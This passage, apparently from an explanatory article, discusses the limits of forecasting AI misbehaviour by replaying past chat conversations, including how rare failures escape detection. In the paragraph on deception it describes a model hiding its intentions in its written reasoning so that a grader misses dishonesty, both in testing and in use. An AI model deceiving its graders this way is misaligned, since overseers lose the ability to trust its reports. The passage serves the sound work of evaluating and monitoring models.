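It is much less useful for rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that their search for new kinds of misbehaviour would reliably find only those occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations, or 20 of the 700,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 7% chance of appearing there at all. Jones's method can cover somewhat rarer failures, but only ones that evaluators already know how to look for.

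Past conversations also contain only what people asked older models to do. If a new model can run a laboratory robot or work alone for a week, replaying old chats won't show how it behaves during that work. The GPT-5.4 forecasts left out business customers, conversations with attached files and programs that use the model directly. They covered one reply at a time, so they would miss someone who changed tactics after each refusal. Williams and colleagues have begun to simulate longer coding work, and an AI judge could barely tell the simulations from real sessions. Forecasts based on these simulations still need to be scored against what actually happens.

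Deception can distort the measured outcomes as well as the forecasts. The grader recognises dishonesty partly from the model's written reasoning. If a model hid its intentions equally well in the replays and in use, the grader would miss the same share of cases both times, and the forecast would look accurate. Weather centres can check a model against weather balloons as well as their own analysis. AI evaluators could similarly have people, or a different grader, read a random sample of real conversations.

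A forecast can also change what it predicts. Forecasting a storm doesn't affect whether it arrives, but a developer that sees a forecast of frequent misbehaviour may retrain the model or cancel its release. The evaluator then can't score the original forecast, and its record covers only models that somebody thought safe enough to release. Evaluators should therefore list the forecasts they could not score.

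Catastrophes are still too rare for any of these methods to score forecasts of them. Even for common misbehaviour, an outside evaluator who published a forecast based on WildChat would depend on OpenAI to report whether the forecast came true.
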